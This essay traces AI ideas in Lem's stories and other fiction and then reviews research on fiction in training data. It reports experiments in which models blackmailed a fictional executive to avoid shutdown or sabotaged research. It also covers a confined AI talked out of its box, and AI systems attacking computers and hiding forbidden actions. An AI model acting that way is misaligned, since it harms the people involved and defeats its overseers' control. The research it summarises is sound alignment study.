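Lem's choice of a candidate, the perceptron, was more impressive. The American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had introduced it in the late 1950s. A perceptron has simplified neurons with partly random connections. An operator shows it a letter or digit, and a simple rule adjusts the connections if it misidentifies the character. Lem preferred this to a machine that reasoned by strict logic. Evolution had produced animals that cope "more or less" well long before any that could use logic, so he concluded that approximate systems must be easier to make.

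This is probably Lem's best prediction about machines. Many leading researchers spent the next few decades writing explicit rules for computers to follow. From about 2012, large networks of artificial neurons overtook rule-based systems at recognising images, and later at using language. Lem deserves credit for backing the right idea, though he did not originate it. Newspapers had covered perceptrons, an early kind of neural network, by 1958.

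Brown goes further and says that Lem expected machine intelligence to evolve, and so foresaw deep learning, the training of large neural networks. But training is not much like natural selection. It repeatedly adjusts each connection by the rule

new w = old w − η × ∂E/∂w

where w is the strength of the connection, E is the network's error on its examples, ∂E/∂w is how fast the error changes as w changes, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose that raising w by 0.01 would raise the error by 0.002. The slope is then 0.2, and if η is 0.1, the computer lowers w by 0.02. Evolution has no such slope to follow. It produces random changes and keeps the ones that happen to survive.

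Engineers choose the layout of the network, the examples and what counts as an error. They don't set the strength of each of the billions of connections, and they can't tell what a system will do just by looking at those strengths. Lem was right that nobody would design the details. He was also roughly right about the reason, which is that a process of repeated correction can find solutions no designer could write down, though he was wrong about what that process would be.

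Lem also considered how a machine might pass from reciting to thinking. He imagined a giant gramophone with a hundred trillion recorded answers, which is still far too few for a conversation. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁴⁰ different strings of ten words. Even if only one string in a trillion is a sensible question, that leaves 10²⁸ questions, or a hundred trillion for every recorded answer. The gramophone also can't follow a question that refers back to an earlier one.

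Its designer therefore keeps improving it, so that it can link facts, recognise the same question in different words and draw conclusions. It ends up as an ordinary intelligent machine, and Lem asks at what point it became conscious. In 1956, Claude Shannon and the computer scientist John McCarthy had already described a machine with a stored reply to every possible input, to show that clever behaviour doesn't prove thought. Lem added the series of small improvements, none of which obviously turns the gramophone into a mind. People who argue about whether chatbots are conscious face much the same difficulty, though the chatbots' engineers didn't start from a list of answers.

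*Summa* also explains why people would hand their thinking to machines they don't understand. In Nautilus's account of the argument, technology protects a society from famine, disease and other shocks, which encourages the society to develop more of it. Eventually research produces more information than human brains can use. Progress breaks down, and the society falls into a crisis from which it may never fully recover. The only way to continue is to automate thinking itself, so people have to give up some control of their future to keep the rest.

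The crisis is the doubtful step, because a society that started to learn more slowly wouldn't necessarily collapse. The companies that built AI in the 2020s also wanted to sell it and keep up with their competitors, rather than prevent a collapse. Their motives were closer to what Butler described in *Erewhon*.

### Indifference

A machine mind that understands people completely but isn't interested in them was unusual in 1961. Lem's Lymphater says his machine would no more serve people than people would devote their whole science and culture to helping eels. Hamilton's metal brain feels no hatred but still attacks a town, and Dneprov's crabs ignore anyone without metal but hardly have minds.

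Lem's reason is weaker, since Lymphater assumes that a being so far above us couldn't care about us. In 2007 the European Union adopted a regulation to help European eels recover, which suggests, among other measures, making rivers passable for them again. The engineers who had dammed the rivers didn't hate eels, and the officials who wrote the regulation were no closer to eels in intelligence than the engineers were. The two groups cared about different things. Nick Bostrom has argued more generally that a being's intelligence and its goals can vary independently, so a superior machine might or might not be indifferent to us.

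Lem anticipated a fear that is now very common among people who worry about more powerful AI systems. They often argue that an AI could do great harm without hating anyone, if it had another use for something people need. This has not happened so far, and the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 do not behave indifferently. Companies train them to be helpful, and they will answer almost anyone.

Lem returned to the subject in *Golem XIV*, published in part in 1973 and in full in 1981. In the book, the American military breeds a series of ever more intelligent computers, using a method called the "invisible evolution of reason" that succeeds just after 2000. The military tries to give Golem, the fourteenth, fixed values such as the national interest, the principles of the Constitution and obedience to the President. In a passage that Brown quotes, Golem tells a group of military experts that American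 supremacy doesn't interest it at all, and it doesn't change its mind even when they threaten to dismantle it. Golem then lectures people about evolution and their own shortcomings, and later stops talking to them.

AI companies also try to give their systems values, and have had better results than Lem's generals, though the values don't always hold in unfamiliar situations. Lem blames the generals' failure on intelligence itself, since a mind can't be both the most intelligent and the most humble servant. Most real failures so far have instead happened because training rewards whatever behaviour scores well, which isn't always what the company wanted.

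The fictional foreword to *Golem XIV* reassures readers that Golem has no interest in power, so humanity is in no danger. The only thing it shares with people is a cool, unstoppable curiosity. But a machine that wanted only to know more could still compete with people for computers and electricity. Lem might have noticed this problem, since he had already written about Doctor Diagoras, whose creatures all try to escape although nobody knows what they want.

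Lem did better with Golem's character. Golem has no personality of its own but can take on any it likes through contact with people. Conill quotes a passage in which Golem says that the engineers who built talking machines expected to find somebody inside and couldn't accept that there might be nobody. Language models can also write in almost anyone's style, for the similar reason that they learned from the writing of a vast number of people.

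Lem wrote an earlier version in "The Hammer", a 1959 story about an astronaut alone with his ship's computer. The computer confesses that it invented Lydia, a woman whose voice he has heard, so that she could tell him what it didn't dare to say itself. It offers to be someone different every day, or always the same if he prefers. This is much like the companion apps that companies now sell to lonely people. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since a search through a large body of work is bound to turn up something like this. But it is specific, the idea was rare in 1959, and Lem saw that loneliness would be the attraction.

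### People as a stage, and machines that build better machines

Lymphater's machine calls people its prelude and preparatory phase. This idea was familiar by 1961. Butler had stated a version of it in 1863, and Campbell's Roal stated another in 1932. In Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930), a later human species builds giant artificial brains that replace it.

Jarzębski finds a much larger version of this in *Summa*, where the evolutions of lifeless matter, life and reason form a single process, with people somewhere in the middle. He asks why reason should spread through a universe that will probably end, and thinks traditional theology is better suited to that sort of question. Antikythera's *Existential Technologies* instead describes two evolutions, natural and technological, which run in parallel, overlap and diverge. If there is one process, people are a stage that ends,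 but two parallel evolutions could both continue.

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, was much clearer than Lem about machines producing better machines. Whether machines have begun to do this is easier to find out than whether people are a stage in the history of the universe, which nobody can test. In a 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design an even better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how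 to keep it under control.

The argument leaves out how large each improvement would be. If every redesign doubles a machine's ability, ten of them make it 1,024 times as able. But if the first redesign doubles its ability and each later percentage gain is half the one before (100 per cent, then 50, then 25, and so on), the machine will never become even five times as able as it was at the start.

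The text of "Lymphater's Formula" doesn't support Conill's reading of it as the story of a machine that rapidly develops itself. Bostrom calls such a machine a seed AI, and says it might leave people only minutes, hours or days to react. Lymphater's machine learns rapidly, because its knowledge spreads outwards at the speed of light, but it has all its abilities from the moment it starts and never changes its own design. It seems to want the second version of the formula, but does nothing to build it.

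An explosion is also impossible in Lymphater's world. He says the mathematics allows exactly two versions, so even if the first machine built the second, the series would have to stop there. Lem imagined one step of Good's argument four years before Good's paper appeared, but he wasn't the first. In Campbell's 1935 story, a machine's makers tell it to build better versions of itself, and Good had sketched the explosion in a 1959 lecture at IBM.

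AI companies now use their own systems to help write the code for new ones, so machines have begun to take part in the process Good described. That alone is not an intelligence explosion, because the gains could still shrink from one round to the next. It is also not much like Lem's story, where the only researcher is a tired man taking amphetamines and the machine arrives complete.

### Stopping one inventor

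When Lymphater decides to destroy the machine, it reminds him that humanity didn't succeed at the first attempt either. Most of the branches that split off from the other primates died out, and one survived. The machine expects its own kind to eventually succeed too, through the work of other inventors.

Sociologists had been saying something similar for decades. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, and asked whether inventions were inevitable. Robert Merton returned to the subject in a 1961 paper. In Friedrich Dürrenmatt's play *The Physicists* (1962), a scientist hides in an asylum and burns his dangerous discoveries, then learns that the director has copied them. In *A for Andromeda* the hero smashes the computer with an axe, and the instructions for building it burn, but in the 1962 sequel Intel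 has built another computer.

How much it helps to stop one inventor depends on how many others are working on the problem. If n groups are trying independently, and each has a chance r of succeeding in any short period, measured per year, the average wait for the first success is

T = 1 / (n × r)

Suppose each group would succeed about once in twenty years, so r is 0.05. With ten groups, the average wait is two years, and stopping one group raises it to about two years and three months. With two groups, stopping one raises the wait from ten years to twenty. If there is only one group, stopping it means that no group ever succeeds. Lymphater seems to be in this last position, since in twenty-seven years of reading the journals he has seen no sign that anyone else is close.

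Bostrom conjectures that if research continues, people will get every important capability that technology allows. This is broader than the machine's claim because it concerns capabilities rather than particular designs. Someone could build a superior mind without ever finding Lymphater's formula. Lymphater searches the journals for his own line of research, on ants and gels, so he would probably skip an article about training a network on text.

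The conjecture about a single inventor fits the events of the 2020s fairly well. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and anyone could read the paper. Several companies in the United States and China now produce comparable models within months of one another. If one of them had closed in 2023, the others would have carried on.

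It would be harder to show that nobody could stop all of them. Lymphater's machine assumes that only the idea matters, and ideas are very hard to destroy. But the leading systems also need enormous numbers of advanced chips, which very few factories can make, so governments that agreed to limit AI could count and inspect the chips. Lem, like many others, was right about the lone inventor, but the stronger claim that the machine must return remains unproved.

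### A confined machine and its friend

In "The Friend" (1959), a computer with no outside connections gets a lonely engineer called Harden to build it a link to a human brain. Conill describes the computer as an oracle, Bostrom's name for an AI that only answers questions. Some people hope such a machine would be safe because it can only talk.

Other science fiction of the period imagined computers that act through people. In Isaac Asimov's "All the Troubles of the World" (1958), a giant computer called Multivac is tired of dealing with everybody's problems and wants to die. When a boy asks it how to help his father, who is under arrest, it gives him instructions that would destroy it, and he trusts it enough that he nearly carries them out. The computer in *A for Andromeda* shows scientists how to create a living woman, who can then act for it among people.

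Lem's story is still the most specific of these stories. Multivac needs only one obedient visitor, while Harden knows what he is working for, keeps it secret for weeks and deceives other people to get the parts. He does this because he has no other friends. Conill says most specialists of the time, with the exception of Norbert Wiener, saw hardly any danger in their work. However, the book Conill cites for Wiener's warning came out five years after Lem's story.

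The idea later became common among people concerned with AI. In 2002 the American researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI in two typed conversations with volunteers who were sure they would never let it out. Both volunteers agreed, within the game, to release it. He kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge whether the arguments would work on other people.

Part of the problem no longer arises, because companies mostly didn't confine their machines but connected them to the internet and offered them to the public. People did become attached to them, though. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested, some as if they had lost a friend, that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Nothing suggests that the model planned this, but its users acted on its behalf for much the same reason as Harden.

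Of the ideas in Lem's stories, this one has held up best. It was specific and uncommon, and Lem's explanation, that lonely people will do a great deal for a machine that seems to understand them, has proved correct. Unlike Harden's devotion to the machine, users' devotion to GPT-4o was not part of a secret plan.

### An inventor without data or customers

Lem was most clearly wrong about who would build such a machine and how. Lymphater works alone, funded by an inherited million, puts part of the machine in his attic and ends up in debt. Conill notes that Bostrom did not rule out a small group or a single hacker taking the last step to a superintelligence. But the leading systems of 2026 come from companies with large staffs and data centres full of chips. Lem could have guessed this, since the computer in "The Friend" belongs to an electronics company, and Hoyle and Elliot gave their machine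 first to the British government and then to a corporation.

Lem was also wrong about where the machine's knowledge would come from. His character Lymphater leaves out microphones, light sensors and everything else that could tell the machine about the world, because he thinks it must manage without them to work like a telepath's mind. Real engineers instead collected as much human writing as they could, along with pictures, sound and computer code. A language model's knowledge doesn't spread through space either, and it stops at the date when its developer finished collecting text, unless the model can look things up.

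This makes people far more important to real AI than to Lymphater's machine, which needed only one builder, who didn't have to understand what he was building. The companies needed the written work of millions of people, most of whom didn't know they were contributing.

In *Summa* Lem predicted that nobody would build artificial people because nobody needed them. He compared building an exact copy of the human brain to turning mercury into gold, which physicists can do but have no reason to. He was largely right about brains, although the European Union's Human Brain Project set out in 2013 to simulate one. He was less right about artificial people. Several companies are building robots with arms, legs and heads, partly so that they can use stairs and tools made for humans, and others sell artificial friends.

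Lymphater says his machine can answer any question, and he has spent nearly everything he owns on it, yet it never occurs to him to charge for an answer. More than a billion people now use AI, and the money they bring in pays for the next systems. A company could hardly sell a machine that took no interest in its customers, which helps to explain why today's systems are so attentive. Having customers also makes these systems harder to get rid of. Lymphater could destroy his machine in one night because nobody else depended on it, owned a share in it or knew that it existed.

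## How the stories reached scientists, and AI systems themselves

In 1951 Alan Turing gave a talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, on a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. He argued that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He ended by saying that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

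Turing had evidently read Butler with some care. His 1950 paper on whether machines can think lists the three chapters of "The Book of the Machines" among its references, though it gives the wrong date for the novel. It is harder to show that Butler changed Turing's mind about anything. Butler's machines improve because people compete to own better ones, while Turing expected machines to improve because they are fast, don't die and can learn from each other. His argument doesn't depend on *Erewhon*. Butler may have given him only a picture of the result that a radio audience might recognise.

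Turing was also more cheerful than Lem's Lymphater about what would be left for people. He expected intellectuals to oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs, but thought they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying.

### Wiener's monkey's paw

Norbert Wiener mentioned Butler in *Cybernetics* but later relied more on tales of magic. His *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) takes its title from the clay man that a rabbi of Prague brings to life in Jewish legend. Wiener writes in the preface that unemployment caused by automation is no longer a conjecture, but he worried more about machines that do what people ask.

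Wiener explained this with "The Monkey's Paw", a 1902 horror story by the English writer W. W. Jacobs. A couple wish for £200 on a dried paw that grants three wishes. Factory machinery then kills their son, and his employer pays them £200 in compensation. Wiener expected learning machines to be just as literal. If a general tells one to win a war game, it will try to win even if everyone on its own side dies, unless the general has defined winning to include survival. The unemployed people in Lem's "Twenty-fourth Voyage" made the same mistake when they asked a machine for order.

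Wiener already knew from his work on feedback that a device corrects whatever error it measures, even if its owner cares about a different one. Jacobs's story made the point easy to remember, and Wiener had been using the story since at least 1950. By 1964 he was also using Čapek's word "robot". In a passage from his book of that year, quoted in The Marginalian (2019), he warns readers not to expect "a comfortable hammock" where "robot slaves" wait on them.

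Fiction also drew on scientists' ideas. Kurt Vonnegut gave Wiener's argument about the two industrial revolutions to a character in *Player Piano*, within four years of Wiener linking it to Butler's fiction.

### The scientists behind HAL

Stanley Kubrick, the director of *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), consulted two scientists about the film. They were Marvin Minsky, who had helped to found the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and I. J. Good, who had published a paper on the ultraintelligent machine in 1965. Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the screenplay with Kubrick, put both men into his novel of the same name. In the novel, Minsky and Good showed in the 1980s how to grow neural networks automatically, which made the ship's computer, HAL, possible. The prediction was unlucky, because in 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on the limits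 of simple neural networks, and many people blame that book for a long loss of interest in them.

Science therefore influenced fiction in HAL's case, but both advisers had also taken something from earlier stories. Good remarked in his 1965 paper that hardly anyone outside science fiction had pointed out that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make. "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously," he added. Minsky said that after reading Asimov's "Runaround" as a teenager in 1942, he never stopped thinking about how minds might work.

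HAL then influenced the next generation. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who later ran the laboratory at MIT, wrote in *Flesh and Machines* (2002) that he saw the film as a boy in Australia. HAL's intelligence mattered more to him than the murders HAL committed. Such memories are decent evidence that a story drew somebody into the field, but weaker evidence that it affected what he built there. A boy already fond of electronics might have become a roboticist anyway.

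### What Vinge took from fiction

Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science fiction writer, drew much more on fiction. In March 1993 he presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. The paper predicts that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended." He called this point the singularity because, as with a black hole, nobody outside can see past it.

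Vinge says that science fiction writers felt the effect first. A novelist who wants a realistic future has to work out the consequences of events, and this becomes impossible once the main characters are much cleverer than the author. He had run into the problem himself in the 1960s, when he sold John W. Campbell a story about a chimpanzee with a computer linked to its brain, then proposed a sequel about a human with the same equipment. Campbell, by then the editor of *Analog*, told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story.

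Fiction gave Vinge part of the idea as well as a way to present it. His reference list includes Asimov's "Runaround", Olaf Stapledon's *Star Maker* and Hannes Alfvén's history of the world for computers. He also quotes Good's argument, but complains that Good did not pursue its most disturbing consequence. Vinge says the machine Good described would not be our tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

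Lymphater had made almost the same comparison with eels thirty-two years earlier. But Vinge's list includes no work by Lem, and two people could easily think of the comparison independently.

Vinge also uses Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), in which an old law forbids machines that imitate the human mind, to argue that nobody can stop the process. He says automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first. Butler made the same argument about businesses rather than governments, and both versions have the same weakness, which is that rivals can agree to stop.

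### Asimov's laws among the engineers

Engineers have often cited Asimov's Three Laws, although his stories are mostly about how the laws go wrong. In 1994 the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni treated the first law as a research problem in a paper called "The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)". They imagined telling a program to free some disk space and finding that it had deleted irreplaceable files to do it.

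Weld and Etzioni saw that "harm" was too vague for a program to follow, so they replaced it with two kinds of instruction. The first kind lists conditions the program must never disturb, and the second lists conditions it may disturb if it restores them before it finishes. Under the second kind, a program could move a file to make room for a calculation but would have to put it back. This method protects only what somebody has remembered to list, whereas Asimov's robots have to recognise harm when they see it. Weld and Etzioni took their question and their paper's title from Asimov, but they based their answer on existing work on how programs make plans.

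Others think Asimov pointed engineers in the wrong direction. In "Beyond Asimov" (2009), Robin Murphy and David Woods object that the Three Laws make the robot responsible for safety. Their own first law forbids people to deploy a robot unless the whole system of humans and machines meets the highest legal and professional standards. A hospital that deployed a robot without training its nurses to use it would break this law, even if the robot obeyed all of Asimov's.

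Vinge's more basic objection was that any rules strict enough to control a superhuman machine would also make it less capable, so competitors would build machines without them. This may well be true of some rules, but a rule can also make a product easier to sell, since few companies would want an assistant that deletes their files.

### Who could have read "Lymphater's Formula"?

None of these routes begins with "Lymphater's Formula". The story was translated into Russian in 1963, Hungarian in 1966 and Bulgarian in 1969, and the actor Martin Held recorded it in German in 1973. The English translation came out only in 2021, after Turing, Wiener, Good and Minsky had died and twenty-eight years after Vinge's essay.

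Despite its late translation, the story could have affected debate in English, since somebody could have read it in Russian or German and described it to a colleague. But a claim of influence would need a letter, a citation or a memoir, and nobody seems to have produced one. Conill's comparison of Lem's inventors with Bostrom's arguments shows that the ideas are similar, but not that Lem's story had any influence. Good had already sketched his intelligence explosion two years before Lem's story was in print.

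The Soviet Union is the best place to look for scientists who read the story, because it was available there early and Lem was hugely popular. His readers there included scientists. The physiologist Vasily Parin, a member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, wrote the foreword to the Russian edition of *Summa Technologiae*, published in Moscow in 1968. This shows that at least one eminent scientist took Lem's essays seriously, but not that he had read the 1961 story. The German recording shows only that a publisher expected people to listen to it.

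Lem did reach English-speaking thinkers through other works. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett reprinted three of his pieces in *The Mind's I* (1981), an anthology about consciousness that many students of AI and philosophy have read. In one of them, an inventor builds a tiny artificial kingdom for a deposed tyrant and then has to ask whether its subjects really suffer. Will Wright, the designer of *SimCity*, has named that story as an inspiration. It is a better starting point than Lymphater for showing that Lem influenced computing.

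### Stories as training data

Since about 2020, stories have also been able to influence machines without any scientist reading them. A company first trains a language model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. The text includes novels, film summaries and arguments about robots, along with much unrelated material. In post-training, the company then trains the model further to behave as a helpful assistant.

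A model that predicts text well has to predict what the characters in the text will do, including those that are machines. When somebody tells it "You are an AI assistant", it may continue the text as a machine character would. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, thinks that humanlike behaviour in AI assistants comes largely from this. For example, Claude once told the company's employees that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

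A simplified formula shows how the stories could matter:

P(act) = Σ P(act | character) × P(character | situation)

where the sum runs over the kinds of character that the text leads the model to expect. Suppose a model learns that an executive is about to shut it down. If it expects a scheming machine in 60 per cent of such scenes, and scheming machines resort to blackmail 80 per cent of the time while other machines do so 5 per cent of the time, the chance of blackmail is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 50 per cent. If new stories cut the share of schemers to 20 per cent, the chance falls to 20 per cent, although nobody has taught the model anything about blackmail. A real model has no list of characters inside it, so this is only a rough picture.

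The example comes from experiments Anthropic published in 2025, in which a model read fictional company emails and learned that an executive called Kyle was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Models from several companies often threatened to expose the affair. According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic's researchers came to believe the cause was internet text that "portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

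In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, and concluded that it had mostly failed to cover such situations. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, but in the test the model was acting alone with access to email. Without relevant safety training, it followed the pattern it had learned in pretraining for how an AI acts in a dramatic story. In a related test about sabotaging research, the model behaved much worse when the AI in the scene had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if safety training had shaped only the Claude character.

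That supports the idea that the model falls back on pretraining, but it doesn't show that science fiction was the cause. The pretraining text also includes news reports, forum arguments and technical papers that describe in detail how an AI might deceive its makers. People who write about the dangers of AI may have contributed as much as novelists.

### Changing what models read about AI

To find out, researchers can train models on data that differ only in their text about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using fairly small models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary web text. For a second, they removed text about AI and hostile mentions of non-human intelligent beings, such as HAL, which took out about 9 per cent of the documents. For others, they kept the ordinary text and added artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the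 total, in which AIs facing serious decisions behaved either badly or well.

Each model then answered 4,174 questions that offered a choice between a good action and a tempting bad one. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make the new model loyal to the old one. The researchers wrote artificial documents about situations similar to those in some questions, but wrote none for the rest, to see whether the effect would spread. The table gives the percentage of bad choices. The last column shows results for the questions with similar documents after post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

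| What the model read about AI | Similar situations | New situations | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Bad AIs added late | 67 | 60 | 42 |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 |

A model that chose at random would score 50, so the rise from 45 to 51 is weak evidence that reading about bad AIs can make a model choose as they do. The model's choices might only have become more random. The score of 67 is much stronger evidence, and the score of 9 shows that examples of good AIs have an even larger effect.

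In the strangest result, shown in the third row, a model whose training had included text about bad AIs from the beginning behaved better after post-training than one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to identify and suppress. If so, removing every story about a machine like HAL from the training data could be a mistake. But they trained only one model of each kind, because each took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, so part of the difference could be due to chance.

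These documents were a mixture of invented research papers, news articles, lectures, science fiction and film plots, so the table can't show how much the fiction contributed. The researchers also tried two sets of stories alone, and both helped far less than the documents. For one set of 5,219 stories, they rewrote out-of-copyright books such as *Huckleberry Finn* to include a cheerful and loyal AI companion. In the other, of nearly 29,000, a virtuous being faced conflicts in different times and places.

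A likely reason is that most of a novel, such as the scenes of the river and the raft, has very little to do with what an AI should do when somebody wants to switch it off. The documents also resembled the test much more closely than the stories did, and a larger model might have drawn the general lesson from the stories more easily.

### Anthropic's better-behaved AIs

Kutasov and colleagues had more success with fiction, using larger models and stories written for the purpose. They had a model write stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The stories were unrelated to blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. Each story described the AI's thoughts as well as its actions, and the stories showed AIs setting boundaries, coping with their own mistakes and staying calm.

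The researchers trained an unfinished model on this material and then on a general set of conversations, and compared it with a model trained only on the conversations. Fourteen million tokens of stories were enough to reduce bad behaviour significantly. A larger collection that combined stories with documents about the constitution cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced bad behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The improvement from this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

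This is good evidence that fiction can change how a model behaves, though the remaining 19 per cent is still nearly one case in five. The result doesn't prove that older fiction caused the blackmail, just as aspirin relieving a headache doesn't prove that a lack of aspirin caused it. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which feature of the stories produced the effect, and that any stories about kind AIs might have worked as well.

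Giving reasons seems to have helped more than good examples alone. When the researchers trained a model on about 10,000 cases in which an AI refused a temptation very like those in the tests, its average rate of bad behaviour over three tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Asimov's robots have only their laws, with no explanation of why people matter.

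The same work shows how easily such training can mislead the people who do it. Training a model on cases close to the test greatly improved its score on that test but not on separate, broader checks. A company that looked only at the first score would have thought its model was safe. Tice and colleagues found similar limits, as their documents made little difference to results on a general personality test and did not stop a model from misbehaving more widely after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

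By May 2026 Anthropic had used these methods on every model it had released since Claude Opus 4.5. That December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reported that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. He was writing about alignment training in general, so his report doesn't disprove the results with stories, but it is a reason not to assume that a model has a good character because it has stopped blackmailing Kyle.

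Lem's story may now be reaching AI models through their training text. The lack of an English translation kept Lymphater from most British and American engineers, but a model trained on many languages could learn from a Russian or Polish copy. Nobody has tested how the story affects a model, and the effect of one story among trillions of tokens is probably too small to detect.

It isn't clear which way the effect would go. Lymphater's machine tells the truth, promises to hurt nobody and lets its maker destroy it without attempting blackmail. It would do extremely well on a test for lies, threats and resistance to being switched off. Lymphater destroyed it because of what he thought people would stop doing once they could ask it anything, and a test of the machine's own choices can't measure that.

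## What studies show about fiction and public opinion

Turing listed *Erewhon* among his references, but most people keep no record of where they got their ideas about machines. They may have forgotten the film that first made them nervous, and those who bring up *The Terminator* might have been just as worried without it. To find out whether fiction has changed public opinion, researchers therefore have to compare groups of people.

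A survey can show that two things go together. Suppose 60 per cent of people who watch a lot of science fiction are afraid of AI, compared with 40 per cent of everyone else. The films may have frightened them. It is also possible that people who already distrust machines enjoy films that match their views, or that an interest in technology leads the same people to both the films and worrying news about AI.

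An experiment avoids this problem by choosing at random who gets the story. If researchers toss a coin to decide which of 1,000 people watch a robot film, the two groups should be much alike beforehand, so a large difference afterwards is probably due to the film. But most experiments last a few minutes, while people may watch such films for forty years. A convincing case that fiction influences opinion would combine an experiment in which a story changed people's views with surveys that question the same people before and after they come across such stories in ordinary life.

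### Four hopes and four fears

The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) is based on four workshops with more than 150 experts, including AI researchers, literary scholars, journalists and politicians. They reasoned that most people know little about how AI works, so their expectations come from the products they have used and the stories they have heard. Those stories are a narrow selection, because plots set in a perfect world are dull and film companies tend to repeat what sold before. This is plausible, but it is the opinion of experts, who did not measure what the public had taken from any story.

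*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, examines 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and identifies four hopes, each paired with a fear that grows out of it. Machines may help us live much longer, but we may stop being human in the process. They may free us from work but leave us redundant, or satisfy our desires so well that we no longer need one another. They may also make us powerful, then turn that power against us. Whether a hope turns into its fear depends largely on who is in control. In the play *R.U.R.*, robots free people from work, make them obsolete and then revolt.

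Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan of the BBC then asked the public about these ideas. *Scary Robots* (2019) reports their online survey of 1,078 people, weighted to match the British population. Respondents who had heard of AI read one sentence about each hope and fear. They said whether they had come across the idea in the media or in conversation, and rated on ten-point scales how they felt about it and how likely it was. The table gives the percentage of answers in the three lowest or three highest points of each scale.

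| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality: let us live forever | 19 | 21 | 25 | 19 |
| Inhumanity: make us more machine than human | 13 | 38 | 8 | 12 |
| Ease: do more of our daily tasks | 53 | 13 | 29 | 48 |
| Obsolescence: make us over-reliant and replace us | 55 | 51 | 8 | 35 |
| Gratification: become the perfect friend | 16 | 30 | 11 | 18 |
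| Alienation: become better company than people | 20 | 51 | 8 | 18 |
| Dominance: provide smarter weapons | 30 | 34 | 17 | 42 |
| Uprising: let computers become more powerful than us | 44 | 45 | 7 | 30 |

Obsolescence was the best-known idea and tied with alienation as the most worrying. Two of the supposed hopes, perfect friends and smarter weapons, worried more people than they excited.

It is much less clear that any of this came from fiction. The question about where people had heard the ideas covered news and conversation as well as stories. Before reading the eight sentences, 622 people described AI in their own words, and only 14 of them, about 2 per cent, mentioned fiction. Everyone who named a particular work chose a film or television series, most often Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, whose title contains the term they were describing. A quarter of the 622 mentioned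 robots, but they may have got the idea from films without saying so, or from news coverage of factories.

More men than women had heard of the uprising (48 per cent against 39). Cave and colleagues suggest that this is because science fiction was long aimed at adolescent boys. People with less education and income were also less likely to have heard of it. British tabloids often illustrate stories about AI with pictures of the Terminator, so one might expect the opposite if such pictures spread the idea effectively.

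### Killer robots and frightening headlines

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, tested the influence of films more directly in an experiment they described on the politics site Good Authority in 2018. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of Hollywood films and series, including several about killer robots, and asked which they had seen. They also asked for opinions on autonomous weapons, which can attack without a person choosing the target. Half the sample answered the film questions first, which should have brought the Terminator to mind. Young and Carpenter also tested whether people disliked the weapons more when they were called "killer robots", the term that campaigners for a ban use.

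Neither the reminder nor the name made a significant difference overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder increased opposition further among the keenest fans. The link between viewing and opposition is only a correlation, because nobody assigned people films to watch. The reminder's effect on fans was tested by experiment, but they were a small part of the sample, so chance could have affected that result more.

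The lack of an overall effect is also weaker evidence than it sounds. When two groups of n people each answer a yes-or-no question, and about half of them say yes, the smallest difference that researchers can expect to detect four times out of five is roughly

d = 2.8 × √(0.5 / n)

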